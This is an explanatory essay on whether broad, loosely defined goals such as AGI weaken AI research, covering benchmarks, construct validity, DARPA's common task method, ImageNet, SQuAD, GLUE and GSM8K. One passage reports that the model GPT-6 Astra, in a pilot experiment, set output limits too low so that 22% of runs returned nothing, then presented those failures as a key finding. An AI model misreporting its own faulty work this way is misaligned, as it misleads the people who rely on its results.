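# Do broad, loosely defined AI goals make AI science worse?

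## The claim and what it would take to show it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are pursuing it, but researchers have no agreed test for whether it has been reached. Some researchers think this harms the science. When a field can't tell whether it has reached its goal, they argue, poorly controlled experiments are more easily mistaken for progress, and narrow results for general ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sets out this case in full. It draws on earlier critics, including Raji and colleagues (2021), who wrote about the chase for top scores, and Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), who criticised unscientific performance claims.

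A research goal is loose if there is no agreed rule for deciding whether anyone has met it. AGI is the standard example, but "language understanding" is also loose.

### Some terms from testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many groups use to compare their systems. The written part of a driving test is similar, since candidates answer comparable questions and need the same mark to pass. The construct is the ability the test's makers want to measure, which here is knowing how to drive safely. Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about that ability. If a learner gets full marks by memorising the question book, her score is genuine, but an examiner would be wrong to conclude from it that she can handle an icy roundabout.

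A baseline is the rival method or simple system with which researchers compare a new result. A new route to work that takes twenty minutes is no improvement if the old one took nineteen. A control is a comparison that would expose another explanation of a result. Most people who take a new cold syrup get better within a week, but so do most people who take coloured water, so a trial needs both groups to show whether the syrup had any effect.

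Bad baselines can be hard to spot. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Press coverage compared this with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models were tested in different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software around a model, which controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, while Sol scored 7.8% in the standard one. Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, eight times Sol's, so the progress was real, but the popular comparison credited the model with a gain that came partly from the software.

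### Why AGI is a loose goal

AGI, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes it, is a loose goal. At Astra's launch in September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

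AGI has many definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects the companies' own wordings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of definition, including one that thirty-three researchers took from the psychology of human intelligence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the definition used by the makers of ARC-AGI-3.

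| Source of the definition | What AGI would be | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Paid work |
| Google DeepMind | AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Mental tasks, paid or unpaid |
| The thirty-three researchers | AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A whole profile of abilities, without serious gaps |
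| ARC Prize | A system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | How little experience it needs to learn something new |

Astra shows how far apart the verdicts can fall. On a test of learning it does very well. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the ARC-AGI-3 games, and for each level took the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the harness with OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. On a test of paid work it fails. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Astra and other models tasks that staff at their research organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and every task would have gone back for revision or been a plain rejection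 had a person handed it in. In one pilot experiment it set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. (A control would have caught that.) Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

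Neither test fully captures the definition it stands in for. The ARC-AGI-3 games are small and closed-ended, and ARC Prize warned at their launch, and again when discussing Astra, that a full score would not prove AGI. The office work in Epoch's test is a tiny part of the economy. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a similar shortfall on a wider sample of freelance projects, where the best system matched a paid professional on 15.8% of them, though those results did not include Astra. The evidence therefore shows only that Astra passes a test built for one definition and fails a test loosely based on another.

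Demanding tests also don't stay demanding for long. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim held only under a definition that counts performance on chosen tasks. It did not hold under the skill-learning definition, partly because the best 2025 contest entry had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry on that test had reached 91.25% by December 2026. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

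The lack of a test is a problem for sceptics too. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim about Astra "because there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. If she is right, a confident denial is as poorly supported as the announcement.

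### How a vague aim might make science worse

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse: an illusion of consensus about the goal; the supercharging of bad science; the presumption that technical goals are free of values; a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives determine the goals; a "generality debt", which grows as researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions; and the exclusion of communities and disciplines from choosing goals. Only the trap about bad science bears directly on experiments, and it has three parts.

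Blili-Hamelin and colleagues begin with underspecified goals. If nobody has said what would count as understanding language, no result can count against the claim that a system understands it, and an experimenter has little to guide the choice of tasks, metrics or comparisons. The vague concept therefore weakens the experiment's design, which in turn weakens the evaluation. Their examples include a 2022 paper that presents a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether this corresponds to the human faculty. They call the problem a lack of external validity. That term often refers to whether a finding holds outside the study, but they define it as whether a measurement corresponds to the real phenomenon, which makes the problem one of construct validity. Since "imagination" and "language understanding" are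 not AGI, the examples support the case against loose terms in general more than the case against "AGI" in particular.

Another problem is the confusion of science with engineering. An engineer can be content that a thing works, but a scientist wants to know whether it works for the reason she proposed, so she has to state a hypothesis, what she would expect to see if it were false, and how large an effect would matter. Following Hullman and colleagues, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that a typical machine-learning paper, which reports a system's accuracy on a benchmark, is often an engineering product with performance claims attached, and that these claims are impossible to refute because the work is hard to repeat. Eryk Salvaggio, one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, drew a historical parallel in an interview for Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence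 Research?* In the 1990s the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the builders of expert systems, an older kind of AI, and found that they were really answering the question "Does it work?" Salvaggio complains that people now treat a working model as confirmation of whatever theory they hold about why it works. A vague goal makes this easier, because almost any success can be read afterwards as a step towards it.

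The remaining part concerns exploratory work presented as confirmatory. Exploratory research means looking for patterns, and confirmatory research means testing a prediction stated in advance. A gambler who notices a run of reds after midnight at a roulette wheel has a hunch, and to test it he must write down a prediction and come back another night. Both kinds of research are legitimate, but a pattern found by exploring shouldn't be presented as if it had been predicted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Herrmann and colleagues, who argue that most experimental work in machine learning is set up to confirm that a new method is an improvement, when it ought to count as exploration. If researchers then frame the finding as progress towards AGI, a reader can no longer tell which prediction the experiment was supposed to test.

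The claim is that vague goals amplify problems AI research already has. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that "every single problem we highlight is one that exists independently of AGI", and that vague language makes them much worse. His co-author Margaret Mitchell went further in the same conversation, saying that under the umbrella of AGI researchers abandon rigorous science altogether. The paper does not support anything that strong. It is a position paper that assembles earlier criticism, proposes a mechanism, and in its closing pages rejects the alternative of keeping the goal and defining it better. It does not count faults in AGI research or compare them with faults elsewhere. If the faults were there already, examples of them in AGI research cannot show that AGI made them worse. Showing that would require a comparison with research that does not pursue AGI.

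### Breadth and looseness

AGI is a broad goal because it covers a great many tasks, and a loose one because nobody agrees on what would count as achieving it. A goal can have one of these properties without the other. "Imagination" about the surroundings of an object in a photograph is a narrow goal but a loose one. The freelance benchmark from the Center for AI Safety covers architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, yet it has a fairly sharp test: human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. A very ambitious goal can also have a clear test, as landing a person on the Moon did.

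Broad goals are more likely to be loosely defined, because any test of a broad ability covers only a sample of it, and people can always disagree about the sample. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to both looseness and breadth. They list eight senses of "generality" in machine learning and complain that most papers leave the word undefined. They also want many goals instead of one grand one, and this objection to breadth would apply even if AGI had a perfect test.

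A precise criterion can also be a poor test. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That can be checked, although people might dispute which profits count. But a firm can make money for many reasons besides the intelligence of its products, so making the rule more precise would not improve its poor construct validity.

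### The links in the chain

For a loose goal to make the science worse by the proposed route, four things have to be true:

1. Lacking an agreed test for the goal, researchers pick tests that are convenient or flattering over tests that measure the ability they name.
2. They then run weaker experiments on those tests than they would in pursuit of a sharp goal, with poor baselines and missing controls.
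3. They, or the people who report their work, describe the results as more general than they are.
4. Journals, conferences, customers or investors reward the inflated description, and other researchers learn to do the same.

Each step needs a comparison with work that has a clearly defined goal and similar rewards. Without that comparison, even a long list of bad papers could have a more ordinary explanation, which is that people cut corners wherever the rewards are large and nobody checks.

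The critics' claim about how loose goals affect testing would be stronger if groups with the same loose goal each chose the benchmark on which their own system scored best, or dropped a benchmark after scoring poorly on it. The claim would be weaker if groups with loose goals were as careful as anyone else when inferring an ability from performance on a task. ARC Prize is a modest counterexample, since it said in advance what a perfect score would not prove.

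At first sight, problems in the step from test to experiment seem the hardest to blame on vagueness. Comparing Astra's score in one harness with Sol's in another is plainly a mistake, whatever AGI means. The critics would need to show that papers about "reasoning", say, omit controls more often than papers about making a program run faster, among comparable authors at the same venues. Equal rates would be strong evidence against their claim.

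Vagueness has a more obvious role in the step from experiment to claim. Evidence for this would be that authors describe similar results more grandly when they can use a word like "intelligence", and that readers come away believing more than the experiment showed. Evidence against it would be that exaggeration is equally common in fields where success is clear, such as drug trials that count survivors. Astra's launch can be read either way. ARC Prize published both scores and declined to call the model AGI, so the loose goal did not prevent a correction. But the lopsided comparison still spread widely, and Constantin admits that her own outlet had printed it.

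The critics need evidence that work with vague, grand claims earns more acceptances, citations or money than equally good work with modest claims. If these rewards simply followed scores or sales, that would count against the critics. The rewards might also be partly causing the vagueness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported, and Siegler thinks Brockman used it as one. If people keep the term vague because they are rewarded for it, a precise definition of AGI would not remove their motive.

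## How shared tests were introduced to curb exaggerated promises

AI researchers were pursuing loosely defined goals decades before "AGI" became a common term, and the field adopted benchmarks partly as a remedy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) recounts that computer buyers used benchmarks first, running the same program on several machines to decide which to buy. In the 1980s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made shared tests standard in speech research. By then, critics had been complaining for twenty years about much the same faults that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues now connect with AGI.

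### Early promises and grand names

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon gave artificial intelligence its name in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They did not say what would count as a significant advance.

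A few years later Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. The user supplied a starting position, a goal, the permitted moves, and a table showing which moves reduced which differences. The program compared its position with the goal, picked a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If the rules did not yet allow that move, making it possible became a smaller goal. The program was general in that the same procedure solved puzzles and proved theorems in logic. But a person first had to put each problem into the program's terms, which was often the hard part.

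Press reports could promise more than the researchers did. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe the perceptron, a machine that sorted 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes. After a press conference in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the computer growing out of this work to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that such confidence rested on an untested assumption that harder forms of intelligent behaviour differed only in complexity from the simple forms early programs had shown. From this, he wrote, people concluded that any mental performance could be programmed.

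An exaggerated promise could still have a clear goal. In 1966 Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system", as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recall in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. That phrase is loose and one summer was absurdly short, but anyone could check the final aim of Papert's plan, which was for the program to name objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

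Some researchers also named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, mocked these "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He argued that a programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove, and may mislead a lot of people, especially himself. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understands. He suggested the same test for data. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but the link "looks much more dubious", as McDermott put it in a passage quoted in *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same mistake. He also thought the General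 Problem Solver should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The renaming test works as a kind of control because it changes only the program's name, so any admiration that disappears must have come from the name. McDermott also mocked another habit. Paine (2009) explains that some researchers treated a list of the shortcomings of a program's first version as if it were a finished second version, which discouraged anyone else from doing the work. But McDermott expressed his faith that people in other fields would turn out "to suffer from equally bad faults". He offered no evidence for this, but if he was right, loose goals are a poor explanation of the faults in AI.

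### Pierce's complaints

Machine translation is a much narrower goal than intelligence, but for years it was also loosely defined. The US government had spent some $20 million on it and related work over ten years when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee, chaired by John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, found that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation".

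Without a way to measure progress, people could be misled by a demonstration. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that produced clear English sentences, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." ALPAC printed some of these after the output of four newer systems, which had translated an ordinary Russian article about space biology. One of the four, essentially Georgetown's own system, left many words in Russian and translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The 1954 output was easier to read because the source text was simple or specially selected, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

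The committee also had evidence from a study by researchers at the American Institutes for Research, who tested how well people understood the same Russian documents in human and machine translations. In physics, readers of the raw machine translation were 21% slower than readers of the human one, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Comprehension was still 13% lower after an editor had corrected the machine translation.

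Hutchins (1996) complains that people remember the report's notoriety better than its contents. Much of its case was economic. One government translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month, so there was little need for machine translation even if it worked. The committee still recommended funding linguistics as a science, without judging it by its immediate use, and funding practical methods of evaluating translations.

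Pierce was blunter in a letter he published alone in 1969, "Whither Speech Recognition?", which Liberman (2010) quotes in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM researcher. Pierce wrote that a typical speech researcher builds an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way", and that nobody gains clear knowledge from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". An experiment would have given the next researcher something to build on, such as a comparison showing which part of the system helped.

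He blamed money and glamour. He thought speech recognition attracted funds the way schemes for turning water into gasoline did, while nobody attracts thoughtless money by offering to cut the cost of soap by 10%. But his list of glamorous schemes also included going to the moon, a goal with a very clear test. His complaint is therefore better evidence that exciting goals attract careless money than that loose ones do.

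Pierce also argued that a machine that could type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker, because people guess much of what they hear. His example, retold in Furui's *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), was that a native speaker of English can follow a conversation on a noisy train when a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce inferred that engineers should wait for the science. By the mid-1990s, however, systems could take unrestricted dictation with reasonable accuracy, according to *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013), so he was wrong about this, though he could still be right about the experiments.

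### What happened to the money

According to Furui, Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research after the letter and resumed it some years later, when a researcher arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His 1973 report found that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that could handle toy problems tended to fail on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. British support for AI then shrank to a few universities.

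Some American machine translation projects continued after the ALPAC report. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found projects still going at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and *ALPAC report*, an account by the translation company Pangeanic, adds Wayne State University. Liberman (2015), in the lecture *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, therefore goes too far in saying that US funding for machine translation went to zero for more than twenty years after the report. The same lecture also dates the gap in research funding for both speech recognition and translation to 1975–1986, which is easier to defend.

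DARPA had made one more attempt before the gap. In 1971 it asked five groups to build demonstration systems for a simple speech task and left everything else about the systems open, according to *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*. One of them, HARPY, relied on brute-force methods that failed with a larger vocabulary or a wider subject, and it brought the field no closer to general speech recognition. Setting a task was evidently not enough when a system could do it using methods that would not work on anything bigger.

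IBM, meanwhile, carried on at its own expense. From 1972, Fred Jelinek's group there worked on general dictation and compared rival algorithms by scoring them automatically on a fixed set of recordings. Liberman calls this a purely engineering-based way to turn Pierce's "experience" into an experiment. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that Bill Highleyman had already set out many of the same principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed his data to other researchers.

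### How the common task method worked

Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, started a new speech programme in 1986. He needed a design that people who agreed with Pierce would let him fund. The result became known as the common task method.

Before the work began, the organisers consulted the researchers and published a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it. Teams could therefore no longer choose what to judge a system on after they had built it.

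Every team then received the same recordings to train its system on, and more to practise with. Previously, a team's impressive result might have come from using clearer speakers or an easier vocabulary. Shared data ruled out that explanation and let teams compare new systems with old ones. David Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards, had warned in 1985 that tests on private recordings with poorly documented procedures "provide little objective information on system performance". His *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes the DARPA tests of June 1988, in which even systems built for one known speaker and systems built for any speaker used the same selection of recorded material.

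The measure was fixed as well, so nobody could pick whichever one flattered their system. The standard measure for transcription is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "buy paper towels today" and the machine types "by paper towels", it gets one of the four words wrong and leaves out another, an error rate of 50%. A computer can calculate this, so the scoring software could be published at the start.

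The organisers kept the final test recordings back until the evaluation, so a system that had merely memorised its practice material would do badly on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the error on such a test is a good estimate of the error on future cases if the test items are independent of the system, come at random from the same source as those cases, and are numerous enough. Claims about how well the system handles speech from a different source, such as a noisy telephone line, would need a further argument.

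The Bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the systems, so teams did not mark their own work. When the results came out, each team also had to explain its methods to DARPA and to its competitors. This partly addressed Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything. A team that won after changing five things at once had shown that its system was better, but not which change had helped. The rules Liberman lists did not require teams to test each change separately.

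### Objections and results

Many researchers disliked the method. Some said it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. Sceptics who sided with Pierce had a deeper objection: "You can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." It's true that a good measure can't make an impossible goal possible, but it can show whether researchers are getting closer, and in speech recognition the error rates fell.

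According to Liberman, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. In the wider field, none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal measure. In 2010, all 274 presentations at the main computational linguistics conference used published data and published evaluation methods. Liberman reports that progress usually came from many small improvements, and that glamour and deceit "have mostly been avoided".

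Liberman has a stake in this method, since he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes shared data of this kind. He also compares two periods that differed in many other ways. He lists faster computers, better statistical methods and more digital text as other reasons for the progress. He thinks the change in research culture probably mattered more, but he has no comparable field that got the computers without the tests. There is better evidence that the method made weak results harder to hide. A team with a poor system could still give a good demonstration, but everyone could see its score.

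### What the method needed

Wayne's method needed a narrow, practical task, and transcription suited it well. People largely agree on which words someone said, and a computer can count the mistakes. The score also measures almost exactly what someone who wants a transcript is looking for, so the test closely matches the construct. DARPA could start with a simple task and make it harder. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* traces the series from an artificial task with a 1,000-word vocabulary to news broadcasts and spontaneous telephone calls.

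The failed programme of the 1970s had aimed at machines that could follow speech with "something of the facility of a native speaker", in a phrase Liberman quotes. Wayne replaced the goal of understanding speech with transcribing it, and tested that instead. Researchers later used much the same format for ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs, and for GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation).

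## From a vague ability to a particular test

Transcription was an obvious practical stand-in for understanding speech, but intelligence, visual understanding and language understanding had no equally obvious one. Researchers who wanted to measure these abilities had to pick a task, and they often picked one that was already available. That was reasonable enough, but some researchers and many reporters then described the results as if they measured the ability itself.

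### Chess as a test of intelligence

Chess has a clear test of success, which is winning. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Good players seemed clever, so it was natural to suppose that a machine would need the same cleverness to beat them.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. A person learns chess with the same brain she uses for everything else, so playing well may be a sign of her other abilities. Engineers can build a chess machine without those abilities. Playing chess well can therefore be decent evidence of other abilities in a person but poor evidence of them in a machine.

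Chess also influenced which methods researchers developed. Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, cite the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2012) on how chess led researchers in the 1960s to focus on searching deep trees of possible moves with the minimax rule, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Other problems and approaches got less attention. We can't know what researchers would have done without chess, but a precise test evidently doesn't guarantee progress towards the loosely defined goal behind it.

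### ImageNet and visual understanding

In the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The organisers collected the photographs through web search engines and had at least ten online workers label each one. They took the class names from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose, and later added 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder.

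ImageNet's creators described it in 2009 as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, later called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision. The share of images that the best programs got wrong fell quickly, from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

But the photographs represented only part of the world's images. According to Raji and colleagues, 45% of them came from the United States, and other researchers found that searching in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, or even of spices. The scoring was also odd. Each photograph had only one correct label, although about 20% of them could reasonably have had several, and a program was allowed five guesses. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, a program that was shown a miniature schnauzer and guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate",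 "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks.

When researchers later rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs, scores fell but the models stayed in much the same order. One group compared 16 models on ImageNet and on several other labelling tasks, and the rankings matched almost perfectly. Yet small changes to an image, such as added noise, could make accuracy drop sharply. ImageNet rankings were therefore a good guide to which method labelled photographs better, but the scores were a poor guide to how well a method would do elsewhere. These results don't show much about visual understanding, which presumably includes more than naming what is in a picture.

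### Three tests of language understanding

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, appeared in 2016. It contained more than 100,000 questions that online workers had written about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer was always a run of words in the paragraph, so a program only had to find where it began and ended. In January 2018 systems from Alibaba and Microsoft matched the expected answer exactly on 82.4% and 82.7% of the questions, against 82.3% for people, and headlines announced that computers could now read better than humans. People were still ahead on SQuAD's other measure, which gave credit for overlapping answers. (Two people can both be right and still choose slightly different words.)

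A 2017 experiment had already given good reason to doubt the headlines. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't change the correct answer. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%, while people's scores fell much less. The systems had evidently relied heavily on finding words similar to those in the question, which worked well on SQuAD because its paragraphs rarely contained a misleading sentence of this kind.

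GLUE, from 2018, was meant to be broader. It combined nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical, whether two sentences meant the same, and whether one followed from another. Its makers had informally asked colleagues for suggestions and received 30. They dropped tasks with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement before considering more ambitious criteria. Raji and colleagues complain that GLUE was a set of problems the field found interesting, rather than one designed to cover the skills that understanding requires. For example, it did not systematically cover negation. BERT, a language model whose success researchers first demonstrated on GLUE, handled negation poorly. Allyson Ettinger found in 2020 that "bird" was still among its likeliest completions of "A robin is not a".

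Systems overtook the human score on GLUE within about a year. Its makers replaced it with SuperGLUE, which had eight harder tasks, including answering questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". It may have been one, but Microsoft couldn't have known that from the score, because nobody had established how far these eight English-language tasks were from general AI, or whether doing better on them meant getting closer to it.

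### Whether a finite test can stand for a general ability

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset could have justified such claims. They borrow a children's story in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. They think a benchmark for general ability resembles this museum, and that expanding it won't help.

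One of their reasons is that benchmark makers usually choose whatever tasks are available, without a theory of what the ability consists of. Another is that the data always come from a particular place, period and language, so a test in English isn't a test of language in general. A third is that some abilities have no natural boundary. Understanding a text, for example, takes knowledge of grammar, which is fairly self-contained and which a person can reuse on any text. But it also takes knowledge of the world, and a list of everything worth knowing about the world would never end.

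Every test is finite, so that can't be the whole problem. A pollster can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a thousand of them, because she has a fairly clear idea of who the voters are and can try to draw a random sample. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can sample from it at random or say how unrepresentative a given set of tasks is. The list is missing because the goal is loose, since a goal that was only broad would still have a list, though a long one. This is a good argument that looseness itself makes tests worse.

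A vague goal isn't the only thing that leads researchers to convenient tests. Before ImageNet, many machine-learning researchers tried their methods on a public collection that included data on irises and mushrooms. Telling one iris from another is a very precise goal. Yet Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, complained in 2012 that a great many of her colleagues had tried to build the best iris or mushroom classifier without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. Critics of vague goals could answer that those researchers didn't care about irises and were pursuing a vague goal too, since they wanted learning methods that were better in general.

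Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for concrete tasks. To study broader abilities, they prefer methods that show where a system fails and why, such as varying one feature of the test items at a time or removing a component of the system to see what it contributed.

### From a score to "can reason"

Freiesleben and Zezulka are more hopeful. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and ask what someone has to assume in order to get from the reading to the conclusion. If M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference, then a valid argument has the form:

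M and A together imply I

A more general inference needs more assumptions, and each assumption needs evidence. The assumptions add up quickly when we generalise from a model getting, say, 90% of the test questions right on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems.

| Claim | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| It got 90% of these questions right | The answer key and the marking are correct |
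| It would get about 90% of new questions like these right | The model did not learn from the test questions; they are a random sample of such questions; there are enough of them |
| It would do about as well on other tests of school maths problems | Different wording, numbers and scoring rules make little difference |
| It can do school maths problems | The questions cover the important kinds of problem, and a correct final answer reflects skill at solving them |
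| It can reason | A sound theory explains what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities, and the tests cover what the theory includes |

Bad luck in the choice of questions is a small worry here. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so if they are a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a score of 90% is about 1.6 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,300) ≈ 0.016

Contamination is a more serious problem. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), uses GSM8K as its worked example. They report that models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions, or close variants, were in the training data. They also warn that language models can be sensitive to small changes in a question's wording that usually don't affect people. A model's score on one set of wordings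 may therefore be a poor guide to its score on another.

To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to read the story, work out which sums to do and do them correctly. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less. Bean and colleagues think the questions are generally a valid measure of performance on school maths. They are more doubtful about claims of "logical reasoning", and would like to know how much of the difficulty comes from reading the story.

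To show that a model "can reason", a researcher would also need quite different tests. Psychologists usually count continuing a sequence, drawing conclusions from premises and planning several steps ahead as reasoning, as Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A model could be excellent at school maths and poor at planning. If researchers agreed on a theory of reasoning, they could test for this and then say what the model's GSM8K score implied. Without such a theory, they can agree about every result and still disagree about whether the model reasons.

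A loose goal therefore does harm mainly at the end of this argument. The critics of AGI are right that a vague word lets people skip the last and hardest assumption. But the word isn't to blame for the earlier failures, since contaminated questions, fragile wording and bad marking would be just as harmful if nobody had ever mentioned reasoning.

When an assumption fails, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend claiming less. For ImageNet, they give up the claim that its error rates hold for image classification generally, but keep the claim that models that rank higher on ImageNet usually rank higher elsewhere. The ranking claim is enough to track progress in engineering.

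Their other example comes from sociology. In 2017, 160 teams entered a competition to predict how teenagers in the Fragile Families study were doing at fifteen, using surveys that researchers had carried out since the children were born. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best score was 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. These low scores may reflect the limits of the data rather than show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The study had only 4,242 families for 12,942 variables, and later interviews revealed influences missing from the data, such as the friends and relatives outside her household who had helped one girl get better grades than predicted. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups.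 "Life outcomes" could also mean almost anything, so claims about them are harder to check than claims about school grades. Drawing a loose conclusion from a precise measurement is evidently not peculiar to AI, and it can make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

### How benchmark makers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers do this work. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper.

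Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Many papers also chose questions for convenience, with 12.3% relying entirely on data that happened to be easily available and another 27.0% doing so in part. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

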